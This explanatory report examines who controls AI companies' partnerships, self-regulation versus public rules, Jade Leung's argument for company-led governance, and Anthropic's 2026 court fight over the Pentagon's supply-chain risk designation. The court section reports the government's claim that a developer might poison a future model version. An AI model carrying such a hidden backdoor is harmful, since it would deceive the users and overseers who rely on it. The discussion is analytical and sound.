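# Who Decides AI Companies' Partnerships, and Whether Self-Governance Can Replace Public Rules

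## Partnerships, self-governance and public rules

AI companies depend on other organisations. They raise money from investors, rent computing power from cloud suppliers, sell to governments, build data centres abroad with local partners and sometimes work with competitors on safety. Such an arrangement is a strategic collaboration if it lasts and shapes what an AI company can build or who can use its products. This includes a ten-year contract for computing power but not a purchase of office software. The stakes are highest in collaborations with frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

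Who may choose an AI company's partners and who sets the limits on that choice are separate questions, though they are often confused. Few people would want a ministry to choose a restaurant's suppliers, but they don't conclude that the restaurant should also write the hygiene code. Similarly, someone can think that OpenAI should choose its own investors and customers and also think that a legislature should forbid some deals or attach conditions to them. An argument for letting companies choose their partners therefore doesn't by itself justify letting them write the rules.

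### Two senses of responsibility

The word "responsibility" makes the two questions easier to confuse. In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who lost his ship. The captain held the winter storms responsible, a criminal court held him responsible for negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the lost lives and property. The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* explains that Hart used the story to separate four senses: the duties of a role, causing something, liability for it, and having the mental capacity to answer for one's acts.

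The important distinction for partnerships is between the authority to decide and accountability for the consequences. In *Role Responsibility* (2016), Cane argues that the role responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power, and he treats accountability and liability as separate matters. He writes about public office, but the distinction also applies to a company's board, which has the power to sign a contract whether or not anyone can later hold it accountable.

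Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include fines, a forced resignation, a veto or public disgrace. Some scholars require only reporting and debate, but Bovens also requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only handing out information. He does not count transparency as accountability for the same reason, since a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.

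Suppose that Halden, an invented AI developer, rents computing power from a cloud firm and, as part of the deal, gives that firm early access to an unreleased model. Halden's board has full authority to choose this partner. Thieves then copy the model from the cloud firm's servers and use it to break into a hospital's records. The hospital is not a party to the contract and cannot see it. In this example, no law requires Halden to report the theft, and no agency can question its managers. The hospital could sue, but it would first have to learn which model the intruders used and where they got it. Halden publishes a blog post about lessons learned and renews the contract, with almost no accountability for the result.

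### Four kinds of collaboration

What outsiders stand to lose depends on the partner.

- Investment and compute deals tie a developer to the few companies that have enough money and chips. The risk for everyone else is concentration, which leaves customers with fewer suppliers and newcomers with no way in. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, were already warning in December 2025 that control over compute, data and large models was concentrating, as Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reported.
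- Government customers may use a model in policing, surveillance or war, and the people on the receiving end have no say in the contract. A government also has means of pressure that other customers lack. In the United States one of these is the supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars its products from specified government work.
- Foreign partners can bring advanced chips, expertise or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) within another state's reach. That can endanger security at home, and it can endanger people who live under the partner's government.
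- Safety work between rivals can protect the public, but competitors who meet to discuss safety can also agree on prices or release dates at their customers' expense. Loose agreements have a different fault. Without enforceable and uniform standards, Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argued in 2024, some firms cut corners and the rest of society bears the cost.

These categories overlap. For example, when a foreign state's investment fund buys a stake in a developer, the deal is both an investment and a foreign partnership.

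### From company policy to public rule

Self-governance means rules that companies write and enforce on themselves, individually or through an industry body. A public rule is a requirement that a legislature or public authority sets and backs with legal sanctions. A Carnegie study of industry self-regulation notes that, strictly speaking, only government requirements count as regulation. In co-regulation, which falls between the two, an industry body or the companies write or apply detailed rules under a public authority that can overrule or punish them. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), an OECD report, treats all of these as a continuum, and real schemes often fall between these categories.

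| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy | The company | The company, or an auditor it hires | Nobody with legal power; customers, staff and investors can leave |
| Industry rules | A group of companies | The group, or an auditor it hires | The group, through expulsion, publicity or contract terms |
| Co-regulation | An industry body or the companies, toward aims that a public authority sets | The industry body or licensed private firms, under a public authority's supervision | The industry body, the public authority or both |
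| Public rules | A legislature or agency | An agency, or an auditor whose duties the law sets | An agency or a court |

The typical company policy in this field is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires and that carry no legal penalty of their own. The newest are the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, ten principles for responsible development drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. Government involvement does not make such a promise a public rule. The accord that six companies reached with the White House in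 September 2026 is also voluntary.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which measures several AI governance arrangements against conditions for legitimate authority, rates the frontier developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability. Companies revise them unilaterally, and no outside body can impose consequences for poor performance. The rating is about how the commitments are designed, so a developer may still keep all of them. External auditors, who check whether a company's safety controls work, can supply some of the missing scrutiny, but their independence depends on who picks them, who pays them and who sees their reports.

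Industry rules apply the same obligations to many firms. The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an association that coordinates risk management among frontier developers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, counted every major developer except xAI as a member and noted that the Forum lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. Without these, enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models once they are in use. The study also finds that industry self-regulation cannot provide cryptographic verification of what companies do, because the methods need a trusted outside certifier. This finding is partly true by definition, since the study assumes that self-regulation has no independent certifier.

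A harder problem for industry rules is free-riding, in which a firm benefits from others' restraint without exercising any itself. If most developers test their models carefully and no disaster occurs, the public keeps trusting AI, and a developer that skimped on testing benefits from that trust as much as the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this a classic free-rider problem wherever firms are rational and purely self-interested. The problem may be milder in practice because there are few frontier developers and they watch one another closely. The OECD lists a small number of firms among the conditions that make industry schemes easier to run.

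Self-regulation schemes sometimes work. An OECD report drew on 23 of them, from advertising codes to video-game ratings, and described benefits such as cheaper complaint handling and higher consumer confidence. These findings are limited evidence, because most of the case studies had not been independently evaluated and the OECD left out areas where self-regulation had not been effective. The report does mention one failure. A 2013 British government survey found that payday lenders did not fully follow the industry's 2012 standards.

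American finance already uses co-regulation. Brokerages in the United States must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body with more than 3,000 member firms. FINRA writes the rules for its members' conduct, examines their operations, and can fine them or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, approves major rule changes and can reverse minor ones. Members can appeal penalties to the Commission and then to a federal court. Thomas wants Congress to set up the same structure for AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) instead propose that governments set the goals and require companies to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses.

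The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), which a newer agreement has since replaced, limited such delegation. It allowed co-regulation only where a law had first fixed the objectives and specified what would happen if the parties failed to comply. It ruled out both co-regulation and self-regulation where "fundamental rights or important political options" were at stake. Many uses of frontier AI would plausibly fall under that exclusion, though the institutions did not have this technology in mind.

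Under public regulation, a legislature or agency writes the rules, and officials and courts enforce them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already bind frontier developers on some points. But companies know far more about their models than officials do, and a law can go out of date within a model generation or two. Companies may also shape the rules or influence regulators to serve their own interests, which is known as regulatory capture. Self-regulation does not remove that danger, as the OECD lists closeness to business among the risks of self-regulatory bodies.

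### Three claims about self-governance

Supporters of self-governance can mean that it replaces public rules, that it fills the gap until public rules exist, or that it works only alongside them. Evidence against one of these claims may not be evidence against the others.

An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, comes closest to arguing that company rules should replace public ones. It says there is "no one in government that can or should try to figure that out" and calls for the companies behind the disruption to frame the rules. Yet it ends by imagining a body like FINRA, which the industry would design and Congress would then give oversight and enforcement powers. This would be co-regulation, which suggests that the argument is largely about who drafts the rules, and much less about whether public power should back them.

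Gavoor (2026) defends the gap-filling claim more carefully in *Governing AI Without Agencies*. He notes that the US Congress is slow and factional, the Supreme Court has weakened federal agencies' position in litigation, and AI policy changes from one president to the next. He concludes that industry self-regulation will be a primary mechanism of AI governance in the near term, with federal support and the possibility of being written into law later. His prediction has partly held. After the September 2026 accord, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework for major developers.

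Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025), in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, interviewed 49 industry leaders, policymakers and congressional staff and found that many companies were adopting ethical principles and internal audits to fill a "regulatory vacuum". Some in the industry admitted privately that voluntary commitments would not be enough to prevent harmful uses. These measures can also prolong the lack of regulation. Gavoor himself observes that companies govern themselves partly to keep federal and state governments away, and that the threat of outside regulation shrinks when they do it well. The reduced threat is welcome if the private rules are good, but if they only look good, it delays laws that are needed.

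The remaining view is that self-governance is useful only with public rules around it. The OECD's 2015 report calls industry self-regulation a complement to government policy. Its more recent working paper, *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, finds that governments increasingly set the objectives and leave the means to private actors under public oversight. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers a version for AI in which a legal duty to carry insurance would in effect force developers into a self-regulatory scheme, with the insurer as its central body. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a plan in which a private AI body does the technical work and a federal agency has the final say, but warns that the history of securities regulation gives reason to doubt that the roles would stay so clearly divided.

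AI developers disagree about how much public control to accept. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers, whose positions range from Anthropic's call for a new agency that could block a model's release to Meta's rejection of any review before release.

### Four questions for any arrangement

An account of who decided on a partnership should name whoever had the power to refuse it, which is often someone other than the person who signed. A cloud supplier that can veto a developer's other deals shares in the decision, and so does a government that can withhold an export licence.

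A useful checker sees the facts for itself and does not depend on the company's goodwill for its fee or next appointment. In Bovens's terms, it also needs the standing to question the company and get answers.

The consequences of breaking a promise have to be weighed against the burden of keeping it. A company that would lose a year's lead by delaying a model will not delay it to avoid a week of bad headlines, while a small fine may be enough to enforce an easy reporting duty. Promises that never became hard to keep are therefore weak evidence of whether self-governance works.

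An arrangement can leave out firms that never joined and can undercut those that did. It can also leave out people who carry the risk without having a say, like the patients of the hospital in the Halden example. In the OECD's case studies, consumer organisations and other civic groups played only a minor part in designing, monitoring and enforcing the schemes meant to protect consumers. In AI, people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate on their own machines, are especially hard to bring in. According to *Beyond Training*, industry self-regulation is structurally incapable of reaching them.

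## The argument that companies should lead and choose their partners

In 2018 Jade Leung made an unusually direct case for company leadership at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. At the time, she helped to lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The transcript, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), argues that governments are badly equipped to lead while the first rules for AI take shape, and that private AI labs are better placed to do it, and possibly best placed. It also argues that the labs have incentives to lead in a way that serves the public, and that outside pressure can strengthen those incentives.

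The talk is about who should lead on rules, and it barely covers who should choose investors or customers. But people who want to leave those deals to companies give the same reasons.

### Leung's case for company leadership

Leung defines governance as the norms, processes and institutions that steer a group of actors towards solving a collective action problem, in this case a global one. In such a problem, everyone gains if all cooperate, but each actor has a reason not to. Governance includes setting rules, agreeing on benchmarks, securing commitments and checking compliance, and companies can do much of this without the power to legislate.

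She accepts the usual reasons for looking to the state: it has political authority, only it can pass laws, and it has an explicit mandate to provide public goods. Her objections are practical. She argues that laws go out of date because they are written as if technology didn't change. Governments lack the expertise to judge an uncertain technology, and they tend either to overregulate out of fear or to do too little too late. AI's problems also cross national borders, which limit each state's power.

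She argues that AI labs avoid these difficulties. They see changes in the technology as they happen because they make those changes. They also have staff, suppliers and customers in many countries and are used to working under several legal systems at once.

Leung assumes only that companies pursue profit, and argues that this can lead them to act well. Badly designed regulation is expensive, as biotechnology firms learned from blanket bans and export controls, so a company has reason to do what a good regulator would want before the regulator steps in. Public anger drives away customers and staff. Companies also need working markets and stable political systems, which a disaster with very advanced AI could destroy.

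Her precedents come from other industries. DNA synthesis companies voluntarily began screening orders for malicious buyers, and a couple of years later screening became US policy. Early encryption products from IBM and other firms largely became American standards. In both cases the government followed the companies, so the examples support letting companies lead but provide little evidence about letting them govern alone.

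Leung herself acknowledged that companies cannot pass laws and that checking compliance often takes an outside body. She wanted a system that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable". When an audience member objected that AI labs are not democratic, she answered that people could plausibly accept less democracy in exchange for speed and better-designed rules. She then admitted that she had not worked out what recourse anyone would have if a lab went wrong. In Bovens's terms, her scheme had no forum that could impose consequences on the actor, in this case the lab.

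### The forum discussion

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied sharply to Leung's transcript, and thought she had compared a caricature of regulation with a rosy picture of industry. Regulators can set broad principles and leave the details to experts. They can also let companies choose their own methods as long as they show that they have taken suitable precautions, or make senior managers legally responsible. The commenter accepted that industry could lead on some matters but thought governments could play a similarly important role. Another commenter suggested self-regulatory organisations, such as FINRA, as a natural extension of Leung's position.

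Two or three years after the talk, a reader asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with it. Markus, a commenter giving a personal view, had become more doubtful about the first two propositions, because governments were now under pressure to act and people better understood which AI policies were sensible. Markus also thought it unhelpful to treat AI governance as a single thing. In Markus's view, companies are probably best placed to help develop standards that later inform legislation, but Markus did not expect them to be best placed to decide how the United States should update its antitrust rules. Markus agreed that companies have some incentives to act well but was unsure that these outweigh their other incentives.

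Dividing governance by task also helps with partnerships. Engineers at an AI company have knowledge that is needed to write a testing standard, and outsiders can inspect the draft before anyone adopts it. But a company that drafts antitrust policy is setting the limits on its own deals, and its expertise in machine learning doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

### Leung's later work

Leung's later work gives the state a larger role. Her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), compares AI with aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She predicts that the law will increasingly constrain AI firms, that governments will press them harder to serve national defence, and that researchers will lose political influence. She also mentions the cynical explanation that the industry's early ethics boards and principles were a hurried response to a year of scandals.

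By 2023 Leung was working at OpenAI and was one of the main contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors. The paper calls self-regulation an important first step but "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" against the risks of frontier models. It proposes safety standards that many parties would help to write, along with reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protections so that regulators can see what developers are doing. For enforcement, it considers an authority that could punish violations and, for the riskiest activities only, a licence to release or even to develop a model. Not every author endorsed every claim, so the paper is imperfect evidence of Leung's opinion. It is compatible with her talk, where she had already called the private sector insufficient, but its emphasis is very different.

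She then joined the government and played a leading role in setting up the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she left her full-time posts as the institute's technology chief and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. She now serves as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

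### The argument for free choice of partners

The argument below is reconstructed from claims by different people, and someone who holds one premise may well reject the conclusion. Leung, for example, never argued that companies should choose partners without limits.

1. Companies know their technology best. Leung says this of AI labs. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies, agrees in *Corporate AI Governance Matters Now More Than Ever* that companies have "unique visibility" into the value and risk of AI in their own businesses.
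2. Companies act faster than governments, and they act across borders. Leung makes both claims, and the Partnership on AI describes regulation as slow by design.
3. Reputation, staff and customers punish bad choices. Leung relies on this punishment, while the Partnership on AI stresses the reward, since good governance can attract talent and keep customers loyal.
4. Officials choose worse, or for political ends. Leung holds the first half. For the second, the Partnership on AI warns that governments may themselves use AI in discriminatory and harmful ways, and Gavoor observes that AI policy changes from one president to the next.
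5. A decision should belong to whoever would make it best, even if nobody elected them. Leung offered a version of this when she suggested trading some democracy for better rules.

Therefore, companies should choose their own partners.

Supporters usually leave the fifth premise unstated, but the argument needs it. The other premises show at most that companies would choose well, which doesn't settle whether the choice is theirs to make.

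### Knowledge and speed

AI companies do have more technical expertise than governments. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, an analysis from IGCC, a University of California institute, cites Stanford University figures showing that nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024 came from industry. But a developer that understands its model may not understand its partners. It may know exactly how well the model reads drone footage and have little idea how an army would use the results. An intelligence agency may also know more than the developer about who controls a foreign investor, so checks on partners often need help from the state.

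Governments can also hire experts. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before their public release and has recruited from both the private sector and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder, but its existence still weakens the claim that a state cannot understand frontier models. A defender of company choice can reply that officials will always learn of a new capability after the developer does. This is a good reason to consult the developer and leave technical detail to it, but it only weakly supports letting the developer decide everything that depends on that detail.

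Speed helps only if a company makes good choices, and does damage otherwise. The Partnership on AI gives the example of the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people used to make fake nude images of others. The Partnership attributes the harm partly to a business decision to put such tools into a social media platform with anonymous users and little moderation. The people in the images had no part in that decision. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives such harm to outsiders as a reason not to rely on self-regulation, because developers who don't suffer the harm themselves will probably spend too little on safety.

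A legislature writing a law in response to one product would also have been too slow to stop the Grok images. But a general rule can exist before the product does, and a company can apply it as quickly as its own policies. For example, a ban on selling to one class of buyer doesn't delay sales to anyone else.

The claim about borders is the weakest part of the case for speed. A multinational company can apply one policy everywhere, but cannot make its competitors adopt it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among the frontier labs does not bind them, so the collective action problem that Leung wanted companies to solve remains. The paper proposes relying on several partly independent centres of control, including the labs, large investors such as pension funds, and the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI. Uniformity is also a drawback because, as *From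 Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes, labs' safety policies apply identically in every jurisdiction, whatever the people there would prefer.

### Reputation, staff and customers

Leung's thesis contains the best example in favour of this premise. In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to process drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large government cloud contract, citing its new AI principles, though it also said parts of the work were outside its government certifications. Employees had changed the company's choice of partner within months, which few legislatures could have done.

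But this kind of pressure is unreliable. Also in 2018, Google was preparing Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and managers reportedly ignored repeated objections from members of the company's security and privacy team. After Leung's talk, a questioner pointed out that Microsoft was willing to sell AI to the government when Google was not. Leung replied that some companies plausibly care a lot about such questions, while others don't and "can get away with it". A boycott by one company's engineers can therefore move a contract to a competitor without helping the people the contract affects.

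Studies of pollution offer a way to measure the reputational cost to a company of harming outsiders. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly examined changes in the market value of companies that broke environmental law. Their sample held 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to Mirova's summary of the same title. For each violation, they measured the abnormal return, which is the change in share price beyond what general market movements would explain, over the two days around the first press report. They compared the losses with the fines, which they could document for 148 cases.

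If a company pays $10 million in legal penalties but loses $30 million in market value, investors may be expecting customers and partners to leave, whereas the penalty alone would explain a loss of about $10 million. Karpoff and colleagues found that losses in market value were about the same size as the legal penalties. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) confirmed this result in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and found that reputational penalties for more recent violations were also insignificant on average.

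A likely explanation is that the people who suffer from pollution are mostly neighbours who don't buy from the polluter and so can't boycott it. Many victims of a bad AI partnership would be in the same position, like the hospital patients in the Halden example. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers compete for scarce researchers, who have more leverage than a polluter's neighbours because they can quit. But in the thesis, Leung expected that leverage to shrink as more people trained in the field.

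The incentives Leung describes also depend partly on the state. In her account, a company behaves well because it fears that a regulator will otherwise impose something worse. That fear disappears if everyone knows no regulation is coming. Leung also argues that companies need a stable world, but a company can still free-ride on the caution of others. Reputation may therefore work best as a supplement to legal penalties, and a case for abolishing the penalties can't simply assume that reputation would keep working without them.

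### When officials choose badly

Government failure is a serious objection to public control, particularly when the government is also the customer. Leung's thesis describes a US state that depends increasingly on private companies for military AI. Officials may want to weaken a supplier's safety conditions to advance a programme, and they can threaten the supplier with measures such as a supply-chain risk designation. The company's freedom to refuse is then one of the few obstacles to a dangerous use, as well as a protection for its own business.

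The same reasoning is a much weaker argument for a company's freedom to accept a partnership. If a developer agrees to supply an abusive police force, its independence protects nobody from the state. The people under surveillance need a limit that binds both the police and the developer, which a contract between the two will not provide.

Officials' mistakes are also easier to challenge in some respects. Someone harmed by an official decision can often go to court, and voters can remove the government, although an election is a clumsy way to object to a single contract. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* found in April 2026 that no institution could compel a frontier lab to change, delay or withdraw a release. It also rated the labs' voluntary commitments as failing on "non-domination", because the people affected by a lab's decisions have no practical way to contest them. So even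 if officials and companies make mistakes equally often, the companies' mistakes may last longer.

### Authority without consent

Even if a company always chose well, people would object that nobody authorised it to choose for others. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully, and he distinguishes this from performance. Social media companies gave billions of people new ways to speak, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

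Companies have tried to answer by copying public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, hears appeals about content and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court does. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they justify only how a company uses its power, not why it should have that power. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about the document Anthropic published on how its Claude models should behave, praising its transparency but distinguishing this from democratic authorisation.

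The objection is more pressing because the companies have so much power. Private firms now decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes this shift from public to private control as a central limit on existing institutions.

One forum commenter responding to Leung disputed the premise behind these arguments, saying that political philosophers have largely given up trying to show that states have a special right to be obeyed, and that a government earns its authority by passing good laws. The commenter argued that a company can earn authority too, because people endorse its expertise when they freely buy its products. A big shipping company, for example, could justifiably have a major say in port standards.

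This reply works reasonably well for customers, but the people most at risk from an AI partnership may never have bought anything from the company. It also misses Abiri's point, which is about what people actually accept. If the public sees a company's power as illegitimate, the company can expect resistance and a political backlash, even if the philosophers consider that power legitimate.

The legitimacy objection also has limits. A company can choose a cloud supplier on price without a public vote, and Abiri does not call for one. He recommends co-regulation, binding legal limits on companies' rulebooks, and ways for affected people to contest the rules, all of which leave room for private choice.

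### How far each premise reaches

The premises about knowledge and speed support only a company's right to choose its partners within public limits. They are reasons for officials who have little to add to stay out of individual deals. But a legislature doesn't need special knowledge of neural networks to require a developer to report the theft of a model, and such a duty would not delay any contract.

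The premise about reputation could support having no limits on partnerships only if customers, staff and investors penalized a company for the full harm its partnerships do to outsiders, and did so reliably enough to deter it. The pollution studies are strong evidence against that. There is still a good case for leaving companies alone when the people who bear the risk are their own customers, understand the risk, and can easily go elsewhere.

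Government failure could support the same conclusion only if every available public limit, including court-enforced liability and simple reporting duties as well as a minister's discretion, did more harm than the deals it prevented would have done. Leung's examples of clumsy biotechnology rules fall well short of showing that. They better support limits that are narrow, known in advance and open to challenge in court, especially when the official applying them also wants to buy the product.

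The last premise, that decisions should go to whoever makes them best, doesn't always favour companies. If a security agency is better at judging foreign investors, or a competition authority is better at judging mergers, the premise implies that the state should make those decisions.

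## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for two purposes. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The dispute is the clearest test yet of how free a company is to refuse to partner with the state.

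### From contract to designation

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin set them out in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon's work.

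Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and launch a strike without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

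In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

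Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary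 who had been negotiating with Amodei, had also written the memo justifying the designation. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, one of which can be challenged only in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The company therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in San Francisco.

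| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
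| Warning the supplier first | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, the secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

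### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the designation under section 3252, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors while the case continued. Her final ruling in August made the relief permanent. She found for Anthropic on nearly every claim but rejected its argument that the president had violated the separation of powers.

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She found no basis for suspecting that the company would sabotage its own model. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government's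 lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

The procedure was also defective. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came instead from Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth also did not explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, though the law requires it.

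Lin's broadest holding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The company's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology. Lin also held that due process entitled Anthropic to a warning and a chance to respond before it lost the right to compete for government work.

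### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered Anthropic's challenge. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war.

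On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those restrictions had stopped the model from doing work that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

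The wider wording of the 2018 law was central to the decision. It covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require an adversary or a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252. The two courts did not contradict each other about what a supply-chain risk is, because they were interpreting different definitions.

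The majority accepted that Anthropic cannot turn Claude off remotely, but observed that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. It also thought Hegseth was entitled to make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had received the Pentagon's materials on 19 March and asked for reconsideration, which Hegseth denied in June.

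Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from surrounding words such as "sabotage" that "manipulate" refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

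If a drone maker openly built in a limit to keep its aircraft away from hospitals, the limit could count, on the majority's reading, as manipulating the product to deny its function. The secretary would still have to show that excluding the maker was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority accepted a brief justification on that point. Henderson's reading avoids this result, but it leaves the secretary to handle an openly restrictive supplier through ordinary purchasing rules.

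### Speech or contract terms

The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which relies on timing. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when he refused the contract term. Henderson did not reach the question because she thought the statute settled the case.

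Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline. She noted that nobody had threatened Anthropic with a designation until the dispute had reached the newspapers, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

The two explanations are hard to separate because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's demand in the same statement. If he had refused quietly and the Pentagon had still designated Anthropic, that would have supported Katsas's explanation. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's general advocacy, but it explains less well why Michael listed hostile press coverage among the things that had raised the company's "risk level". Lin also had more to explain, because her case included the ban on use by all federal agencies and the order to contractors. A disagreement over military contract terms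 is a poor reason to stop a housing regulator from using Claude.

### The request for a rehearing

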